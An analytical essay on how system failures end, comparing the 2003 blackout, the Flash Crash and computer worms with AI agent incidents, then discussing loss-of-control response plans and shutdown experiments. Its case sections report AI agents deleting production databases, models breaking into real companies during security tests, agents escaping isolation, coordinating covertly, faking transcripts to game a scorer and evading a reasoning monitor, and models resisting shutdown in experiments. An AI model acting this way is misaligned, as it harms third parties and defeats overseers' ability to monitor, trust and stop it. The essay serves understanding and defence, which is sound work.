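In the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed an explanation for why some systems have a high R. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways the operators don't expect and can't follow at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that there is so little slack between the parts that trouble in one quickly reaches the next. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if no single component fails badly, and not because they are frequent.

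During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings. The operators had more instruments than they would have had in a simpler plant, which left them more confused.

Williams and Yampolskiy explain that Perrow's theory implies a trade-off. Centralising a system makes it less complex but couples it more tightly, while decentralising does the opposite. If one agent runs every pump at the utility, the engineers have a single system to understand, but one bad decision affects the whole region. Giving each station its own agent may keep a bad decision local, but it introduces interactions between agents that nobody has anticipated.

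The main objection is that some organisations run dangerous systems for decades without a major accident. According to high reliability theory, they do this by training constantly, often in simulations, keeping redundant equipment, and letting people on the spot make decisions within a strong common safety culture. Williams and Yampolskiy favour a reconciliation by Shrivastava and colleagues, based on time. An accident that is inevitable in the long run hardly matters if the system will be retired first. But a good safety record makes people complacent, and everyday practice drifts from the written procedures. This goes unnoticed until an emergency requires everyone to work closely together and they find they no longer can.

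Perrow's theory predicts more accidents of this kind in automated systems. Williams and Yampolskiy expect that giving AI components a broader role will make systems harder to understand. Automation often tightens coupling too, because software can pass on a mistake in milliseconds, while a clerk might have taken days and might have noticed it. This mechanism seems right to me, but it concerns how accidents start and spread, and gives us no reason to expect that anything will be in charge afterwards. Perrow's accidents don't require misaligned aims, and his theory explains little about how they end, so we have to look at cases to find out.

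### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, put the lost load at 61,800 megawatts and cited estimates that the blackout cost the US $4 billion to $10 billion.

In the blackout of August 14, 2003, power lines in northeast Ohio began failing one after another at 15:05, some because they touched branches that the utility hadn't trimmed. The situation remained manageable for an hour. Then, at 16:05:57, a major line called Sammis-Star disconnected, and by 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had gone down, most of them in the last three minutes.

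Protective equipment caused much of the failure's spread. A protective relay measures the voltage and current on a line and disconnects the line when the readings indicate a short circuit. A badly overloaded line can produce similar readings. Sammis-Star had no short circuit when its relay disconnected it. Over the next five minutes, thirteen other important lines were disconnected in the same way, and each disconnection shifted load onto the remaining lines. The Task Force thought that, without these rapid disconnections, the lines might have held for another 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for people to recognise the problem and act.

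According to the Task Force, a cascade "cannot be stopped by human intervention once started", but this one stopped by itself after affecting about 10% of the load on the eastern North American grid. The surges weakened with distance, and dense networks of high-voltage lines absorbed them. Relays also automatically disconnected the unstable northeast from the grid to the south and west. The northeast then broke up into electrical islands. Most of New England kept its power because its generators could roughly meet local demand. Elsewhere, automatic equipment cut off customers to restore the balance, with mixed results. New York State shed more than 10,000 megawatts of load this way, but New York City still lost power.

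The blackout was partly self-limiting and partly contained. Inside the dark areas, the cascade ended because almost no generators were still running. At the edges, it ended largely because of equipment people had already installed, including the automatic load-shedding that the region adopted after an earlier blackout in 1965.

The same precautions are why power could be restored within days. Violent swings in frequency can break a turbine's blades, so power plants disconnect themselves before that happens. This made the blackout larger, but it left the plants in good condition to restart. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, but building new generators would have taken far longer.

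The Task Force found that cutting 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed might have prevented the cascade. That is about a fortieth of the load eventually lost. The area had no automatic system for cutting load in this way.

### The Flash Crash

A much simpler device ended the failure in the Flash Crash. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and CFTC.

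An investment firm had set an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index). Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' account of what followed. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, while prices fell rapidly and sellers far outnumbered buyers. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and began to recover.

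CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave buyers time to return. It had an interest in this explanation, but slides the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented in May also date the start of the rebound to the pause.

The selling algorithm kept running until 2:51, by then selling into a rising market, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts. The pause stopped the crash without removing its original cause, by breaking the link between one fall in price and the next. In the branching model, it brought R below 1. This is encouraging for anyone who has to contain a failure without understanding it, because finding the cause can take months.

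We can't know whether the crash would have ended without the pause, though bargain hunters would presumably have stepped in at some price. The pause covered only one market. Around the same time, buyers were disappearing from individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at absurd prices. Stopping the crash didn't reverse these trades, so exchanges had to cancel them afterwards.

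### The Slammer worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Slammer, also known as Sapphire, appeared on 25 January 2003 and was the fastest worm anyone had seen. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software for which a patch had been available since the previous summer. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 in under two and a half minutes.

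The Slammer worm took about ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines, of which there were at least 75,000. Two of the things that make a failure self-limiting slowed its spread. The worm chose its targets at random, so as it spread, more and more of its attempts hit machines that were already infected or immune. It also sent so much traffic that its copies competed with each other for bandwidth.

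Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic. This made no difference to the spread, which was nearly complete by then, but it reduced the flood of data that was causing most of the harm, including cancelled flights and cash machines that didn't work. Whether the failure was self-limiting therefore depends on whether we mean the spread, which ended by itself, or the congestion, which ended at least partly because people intervened.

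The operators were also lucky that Slammer used a network port (a numbered channel for a particular kind of traffic) that few essential services needed. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. Even if a failure can be contained in theory, there may be nobody willing to accept the harm that containing it would cause.

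They also imagine a worm that spreads for ten minutes and then goes silent. To anyone watching network traffic, it would look like a self-limiting failure. But the attackers would still have tens of thousands of compromised machines to use later, and it might take days just to identify the attack.

### The Conficker worm

Conficker came fairly close to that scenario. It began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft issued a patch. It was built to create a botnet, a network of infected computers that someone can control remotely. At its height it controlled over 10 million machines, according to *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019).

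The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the effort to stop the Conficker worm. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of these addresses to issue orders, so a volunteer alliance of companies, researchers and internet registries set out to register or block them all first. The worm's author responded in early 2009 with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April. The alliance had less than three weeks to arrange cooperation with more than 100 countries. It largely succeeded, and the worm's author never gained proper control of the infected computers.

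One or more people learned how to get around the latest defences and updated the worm accordingly. Anyone who saw only the worm might have thought it was learning by itself. Its built-in mechanisms for preventing removal were fixed code, so it stopped adapting once nobody was updating it.

Conficker didn't go away, however. The alliance thought its biggest failure was not cleaning up the infected computers. *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, January 2011) reported that the code was still in infected machines, even though its author could no longer command them. According to the Rendon Group, there were still millions of these machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million infected machines six years after the alliance had cut off the botnet, although the attackers had long since abandoned it. In the median country, the number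 of infected machines fell by only 37% a year, and the study suggests that some of this decline may have come from people buying new computers. Bekker estimates that as many as 500,000 machines were infected in 2019.

Conficker lasted this long because it could keep spreading. Infected machines kept scanning for others without the patch, and one version also spread on USB sticks. In January 2009 a security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers were still unpatched, and people with pirated copies of Windows often couldn't get the patch. Cleaning one machine left the others infected, and a machine that someone cleaned but didn't patch could catch the worm again.

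A failure can persist for years without being a takeover, as the Conficker worm did. By 2019 it was more than ten years old and had outlasted both its author's interest and a large international campaign against it. Yet it never took a decision away from anybody, and the owner of an infected computer could always wipe and patch it. Most of the remaining owners probably didn't know about the worm or didn't care. It persisted because owners didn't make millions of small repairs that they could have made. So when an AI-caused failure drags on, we should ask whether people have tried to end it and failed, or whether nobody has been responsible for ending it.

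Conficker also shows that a failure is much easier to end when the means are already in place. The exchange's pause took five seconds and the relays in 2003 acted within minutes, because people had installed both long before they needed them. The alliance against Conficker spent months inventing its defence while the worm was spreading. Past accidents may therefore make the next one look more self-limiting than it will be. Many of them ended because somebody had prepared for them, often after an earlier disaster, and a utility that connects an AI agent to its pumps has no such protection unless someone builds it.

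## What AI-caused failures have looked like so far

The AI failures that have become public are mostly deleted data, outages, stalled machines and break-ins. None of the AI systems involved could have kept running without people, because each ran on computers that a company was powering and paying for. One of the four questions therefore has the same answer in every case, but the answers to the other three vary, and so does the part that AI played.

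### Deleted databases

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job for PocketOS, which sells software for running car rental businesses. It was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When a login didn't work, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

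Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it had the access to do so. Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but hadn't made it obvious which one to pick. Railway expected people to delete volumes through its dashboard, where they would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent sent its command through the interface that programs use, where deletion was immediate.

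The deletion also made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, but they still existed. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case a data centre is destroyed. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, and Railway's chief executive both say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two getting in touch. Most of the disruption therefore came from waiting for someone who could reach a surviving copy.

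The deletion stopped on its own after nine seconds, when the agent had nothing left to delete, but the harm to the business would have continued until someone restored the rental companies' bookings. The agent didn't resist the repair. When Crane confronted it, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. That may well be what happened, but a language model can give a plausible account of its reasons even when the account is false.

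In February 2026, an AI agent destroyed the database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, while a person was watching. Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using the agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. He had left the file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and started building duplicates. He asked the agent to remove the duplicates, and meanwhile fetched the old file and gave it to the agent for comparison. The agent started using the old file, which described the live platform, as its list. It then announced that it would have Terraform destroy everything on the list.

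Grigorev thought this was sensible and let it go ahead. It deleted two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic snapshots. Amazon support found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev calls the incident his own fault. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, and he had overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. But the case also shows that having a human approve each step can fail to prevent such accidents when the approver misunderstands the system. Grigorev had the chance to object and didn't, because he was wrong about what was on the list. The agent had just changed the system, and he hadn't noticed.

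Each business recovered its data from a copy that the hosting company held and the customer couldn't see. Without that copy, the data would have been gone for good. Even then, the incident would have been nothing like a takeover, because the agent would not have stopped the owners from revoking its access, starting again with an empty database and asking their customers to fill it in.

In July 2025, a Replit agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though the user, Lemkin, had declared a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems (Fortune, 2025). In Stix and colleagues' terms, the freeze withdrew the agent's permission but left the affordance in place. Grigorev has since removed the affordance from his own agents, which no longer execute commands, and he runs every destructive command himself. Railway has extended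 the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs.

### Outages at Amazon

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, went down for 13 hours in a region in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked the interruption to Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon both uses and sells. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

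Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI, because access controls had been misconfigured. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions and prompting no customer inquiries. It argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* quotes a company statement that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than intended.

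I don't think the two accounts conflict. The permissions explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. A human engineer with the same permissions would probably have fixed the fault and left the rest alone, although human engineers have deleted the wrong thing before. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems. That fits this reading, because correcting the permissions would have been enough if they had been the whole problem.

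Neither side is a neutral witness, since the newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon has a product to defend. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leadership had set a goal for 80% of staff to use Kiro every week. The newspaper and Amazon also disagreed about whether there had been a second AI-related disruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was only about where it happened.

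A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had several outages, including one in which more than 22,000 users reported problems. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report about internal documents that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", some of them relating to "Gen-AI assisted changes". In a second rebuttal, Amazon said none of the recent incidents had involved AI-written code and only one had involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

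If Amazon is right about the wiki, the AI tool only gave advice, and a person followed it as they might have followed a bad manual. Such cases may become common, but the question of whether the system resists hardly applies to them. It does apply to Kiro, and nobody has suggested that the agent opposed the engineers who restored the service. A 13-hour outage of a billing tool is a small accident whichever account of its cause is right.

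### Stalled cars and home devices

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for an employee to confirm that they should proceed. Waymo (2025) said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at about the same time that the staff fell behind. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on.

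The city's records are less flattering to the company than its own figure of 7,000. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. People had to move about 60 of the cars by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another delayed a fire crew by several minutes on its way to the substation fire that had caused the stoppage.

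AI did not cause the power cut, but the design of Waymo's cars contributed to the stoppage. A human driver doesn't have to ask anyone for help at a dark traffic light. The cars stopped because Waymo had designed them to ask for help in uncertain situations. That rule is sensible for a single car, but when hundreds of cars need help for the same reason, they can block the city even if each one follows the rule correctly. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued after the stoppage that the federal government should make sure there are backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

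The stoppage didn't end by itself, because a car waiting for an answer keeps waiting. Smart Cities Dive quotes Waymo as saying that it directed the fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to depots in waves. Service resumed a day later. The cars didn't resist anyone's attempts to regain control, but for some hours the city, which most wanted control back, had to rely on Waymo to take it. GSMinfo reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, and at first even the mayor couldn't get through. Waymo suspended the service after he reached one of its chief executives and demanded a halt.

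AI's role in a stoppage in Wuhan, China, is less clear. One evening in spring 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) quotes the police's preliminary finding of a "system malfunction", which could mean a fault in the driving software, a server or the network. The police reported no injuries. The car doors opened from the inside, but some passengers were too frightened to get out. One had read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came.

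On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again, this time because they had run out of charge in gridlock. One drove over a lit firework and caught fire, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). The stalled cars had used up the power they needed to keep driving, but they still caused harm because they were in the way, and a car is harder to move without power. Switching a machine off therefore helps only if the machine does less damage when it is off.

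With home devices, it is easier to tell whether an AI system caused a failure or was disrupted by it. In October 2025, a 15-hour outage of Amazon's cloud disrupted Alexa, the voice assistant many people use to control devices at home, along with services such as Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget. Alexa stopped working because it depended on distant servers. As in the CrowdStrike outage, no decision by an AI system was involved. Such incidents show that connected devices are fragile, but they are not evidence about what AI agents do.

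### Break-ins during security tests

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These cases are the most relevant to loss of control because the models did skilled, persistent work that nobody had meant them to do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three cases, and in September Anthropic published an alignment assessment that added a fourth. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where they could search. A misconfiguration in the test environment, which the contractor Irregular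 had built, had in fact left the internet connection open. The four models behaved differently:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and in each it recognised that the company was real and carried on. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
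- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it concluded that the company was real, it stopped.

In July, Anthropic considered the three cases it then knew about closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything they encountered was simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers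 showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. It described this as biased reasoning and their willingness to cause harm for the sake of the task as recklessness, and judged both to be misaligned. It also said it should not have made such strong claims in July based on what Claude said it believed. The experiments also made the research model's restraint look less impressive, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

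"Misaligned" has a slightly unusual sense here: the models went further to solve the exercise they had been given than Anthropic had intended. Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal beyond the exercise. They never tried to conceal evidence of their actions, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. On these findings, the answer to the question about resistance is no.

The finding about concealment is only partly reassuring, because a model's reasoning can reach a convenient but false conclusion and mislead its overseers without hiding anything. Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that everything was simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

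No one stopped any of these runs, because no one knew that the models had left the simulation. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The repository's security systems removed the malicious package, the research model broke off its attack, and the other runs eventually ended. Anthropic could have shut the models down at any moment, but for months it had no reason to. Two of the three victims in the first report had not noticed anything by the time Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. An owner can restore deleted records and replace stolen passwords, but can't undo the copying of data.

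Newer models do better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, though not well. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to real systems.

The cases at Meta and Google looked similar. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving the model internet access. Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran (Willison, 2026). The same contractor's tests were involved at all three developers, so the containment failures were not independent. The cases are better evidence about the models, because models from three different developers attacked real targets when they had the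 chance.

Misconfiguration does not explain every failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident at OpenAI was by far the largest of these break-ins. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors gave the other companies' models internet access, while OpenAI's agents broke out of isolation and reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability.

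OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a series of events that began in May. Agents in training runs were supposed to be isolated from each other, but some discovered that they could leave messages in an internal service for downloading software. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the problem didn't know how significant it was. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and regained internet access.

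Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Their aim was narrow. Many had been given test problems that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

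The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators examined, contain commands or outputs faked by an agent. All the fakes they found were small tests, meant to fool the scorer, not the staff. But a faked record misleads a human investigator just as well as a scorer, so this case is worse on concealment than the Claude cases.

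Some agents refused to take part. One described the activity on the board as clearly unethical and left, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in quickly.

The attack on Hugging Face faded partly by itself. By 12 July many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators identified, and the break-in had produced little that helped with cheating. But from 13 July other activity turned towards OpenAI's own network, where agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin shutting down the test runs. It later quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of the main model involved. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability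 of its products. However, the agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and copied some of it into a public dataset.

From the outside, the second week of July looks like the captured utility, because engineers made a repair and the agents undid its effect within days. But OpenAI still controlled the computers on which the agents ran, and could end the runs once it understood the problem. It was slow to do so because it hadn't been watching them. OpenAI later found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but the system had not been running on these tests.

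OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get. The incident was much larger in scale than the other cases described here, but it didn't interrupt anyone's electricity or water, and as an outage it was minor compared with the 2003 blackout. What the agents were able to do is much more worrying than the damage they did.

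### Failures missing from the record

Accounts of these events vary in quality. The OECD's incident monitor, a widely used source, collects news about AI failures and summarises it with AI. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway restored everything. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) states that Grigorev lost the data but omits that he got it back. A count of permanent losses based on these summaries would wrongly include both incidents.

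The monitor also has two entries for the break-in by Meta's model. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) counts the same event as harm to property, because the model altered the other company's internal systems. The AI Incident Database instead files press reports of the Kiro outage alongside Amazon's rebuttal, which is fairer to both sides but leaves readers to work out the cause.

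Most of what we know about the break-ins comes from the companies whose models were responsible. There was an outside investigation at OpenAI, but the company set the dates it covered, as Fortune (2026) points out, and these left out the agents' takeover of the research cluster. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

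Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

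A company also has to search its records before it can report what is in them, so a developer that has never done so can honestly say that it knows of no break-ins. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed a case. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar severity.

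A news story from the day of a deletion can make the damage look more permanent than it was, while a company describing its own accident has reasons to understate it. Failures that nobody noticed are missing, so we can't use the public cases to estimate how often AI agents go wrong. The missing cases matter more for some of the four questions than for others, because an AI system that locked a city out of its water supply would be hard to keep out of the news, while one that quietly acquired access it didn't need might never appear in any database. Anthropic found the January break-in only in August, while compiling transcripts for an outside investigator.

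## Whether the system resists being stopped

When a repair fails, engineers have to work out whether it missed the fault or something is working against them. A faulty backup, for instance, will restore the same wrong pump settings every night until somebody checks it. If an agent is overwriting the restored files, a better backup won't help, and the agent may try something else when the engineers lock the files.

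Countering a repair doesn't take much intelligence. A thermostat turns up the heating when someone opens a window to cool the room. But that is all it can do, so anyone can defeat it by switching off the boiler. The agent at the captured utility counters three different repairs, and nobody knows whether it could counter a fourth. Resistance is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how many kinds of repair a system can counter and whether it can work out how to counter new ones.

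### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a May 2026 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, uses this difference to propose response measures for incidents in which people could regain control, but only by accepting extreme losses. It separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, which come from how people and systems interact. For example, AI agents might respond to each other too fast for anyone to intervene, or compete for electricity until they exhaust the supply. A society might also rely on AI for so long that it forgets how to run its infrastructure without it.

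In this account, accidental dynamics stop when people break the connections that sustain them, as a circuit breaker does. Once things have slowed down, people can investigate and then quickly reset the breaker. Gruetzemacher's examples include trading halts, automatic disconnections in a power grid, and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor.

A quick reset is dangerous against an adversary. If a copy of the agent survives on a forgotten server, switching the network back on brings back the original problem, and the agent may have learned from the engineers' first attempt to stop it. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. People with the necessary authority approve increasingly severe measures, and each measure stays in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

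He distinguishes three classes of response, according to how much disruption the incident justifies:

| Class | Scale of the response | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalating measures against adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to about one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI built to counter the adversary |
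| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency controls on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic collateral damage |

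All three classes work mainly by taking away things that an AI system needs to keep running. Class 2 would take away many things that people also need, so billions could lose access to water, food or medical care. Gruetzemacher would reserve this class for cases where humanity's disempowerment is imminent and has been verified with extremely high confidence. He considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for it, since a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

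He also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that a broken breaker disconnects the system instead of leaving it running. At a utility, the breaker should cut off the agent's access but leave the pumps working under manual control.

One of the accidental cases doesn't fit the scheme well. If a society has forgotten how to run its pumps without AI, disconnecting the AI causes the disaster the breaker was supposed to prevent. Breaking connections suits failures that move quickly, but when dependence has grown over years, people have to relearn the skills before disconnecting the AI.

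A larger gap, which Gruetzemacher acknowledges, is that the plan doesn't explain how to recognise which kind of incident is under way.

### What shutdown experiments have found

An AI system doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being shut down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems in *The Shutdown Problem*, which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even at a cost. A simplified case shows why. Suppose an agent tries to get the highest expected score. It scores U if it carries on and P if someone presses its shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability g. By interfering, the agent can reduce that probability to f. Its expected scores are

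leaving the button alone: (1 − g)U + gP

interfering: (1 − f)U + fP

so it gains (g − f)(U − P) by interfering, which is positive whenever U is greater than P. If the agent scores 10 for finishing its task and 2 for stopping halfway, and interfering cuts the chance of shutdown from 90% to 10%, the gain is 6.4 points. The agent would interfere even if doing so cost it 6 points. If stopping scored higher than carrying on, it would do best to get itself shut down.

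Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent's preferences can depend on what people ask of it. For example, his dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. He also points out that an agent may have several goals, and that respect for what people want might outweigh the advantages of staying switched on. Only experiments can show whether actual models behave more like the dog or the score maximiser.

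The most comprehensive experiment Thorstad found, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, first appeared in 2025. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and had them fetch each new problem with a command. Partway through, each model received a message warning that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

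An added instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over all others. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which discusses how to govern the stopping of AI agents, reports that the experiment included over 100,000 trials and gives a higher maximum rate of 97%, even with explicit instructions to allow shutdown. The rate evidently depends heavily on the model and the wording.

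The models had conflicting orders, though, since they couldn't both finish the problems and accept a shutdown before the end. According to Thorstad, when a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models that they could allow the shutdown by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

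This is hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive, which the threat of replacement should have triggered. More likely, the models were just trying to finish the maths problems. That is only partly reassuring. An engineer who has to stop an agent urgently may not have time to write a message that resolves every conflict among its instructions. And the thought "I can't finish if I'm switched off" applies to almost any task, so better reasoners may arrive at it more often. On the other hand, if one clear sentence overrides that thought, developers can include it everywhere. The disagreement is about whether clear instructions will keep working as models take on longer and more ambitious tasks, which tests on maths problems can't settle.

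Thorstad also objects that the models would have done no significant harm by carrying on, that the experiment used a single task, and that only Grok 4 kept resisting in large numbers after the added instruction. In the more recent *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) covered many more tasks. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of programming work and observed what a model did next. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, varying the task and the wording and timing of the request. The models could also check whether a request came from the authorised operator. Without this check, anyone could sabotage an obedient agent by sending it a message that says "stop".

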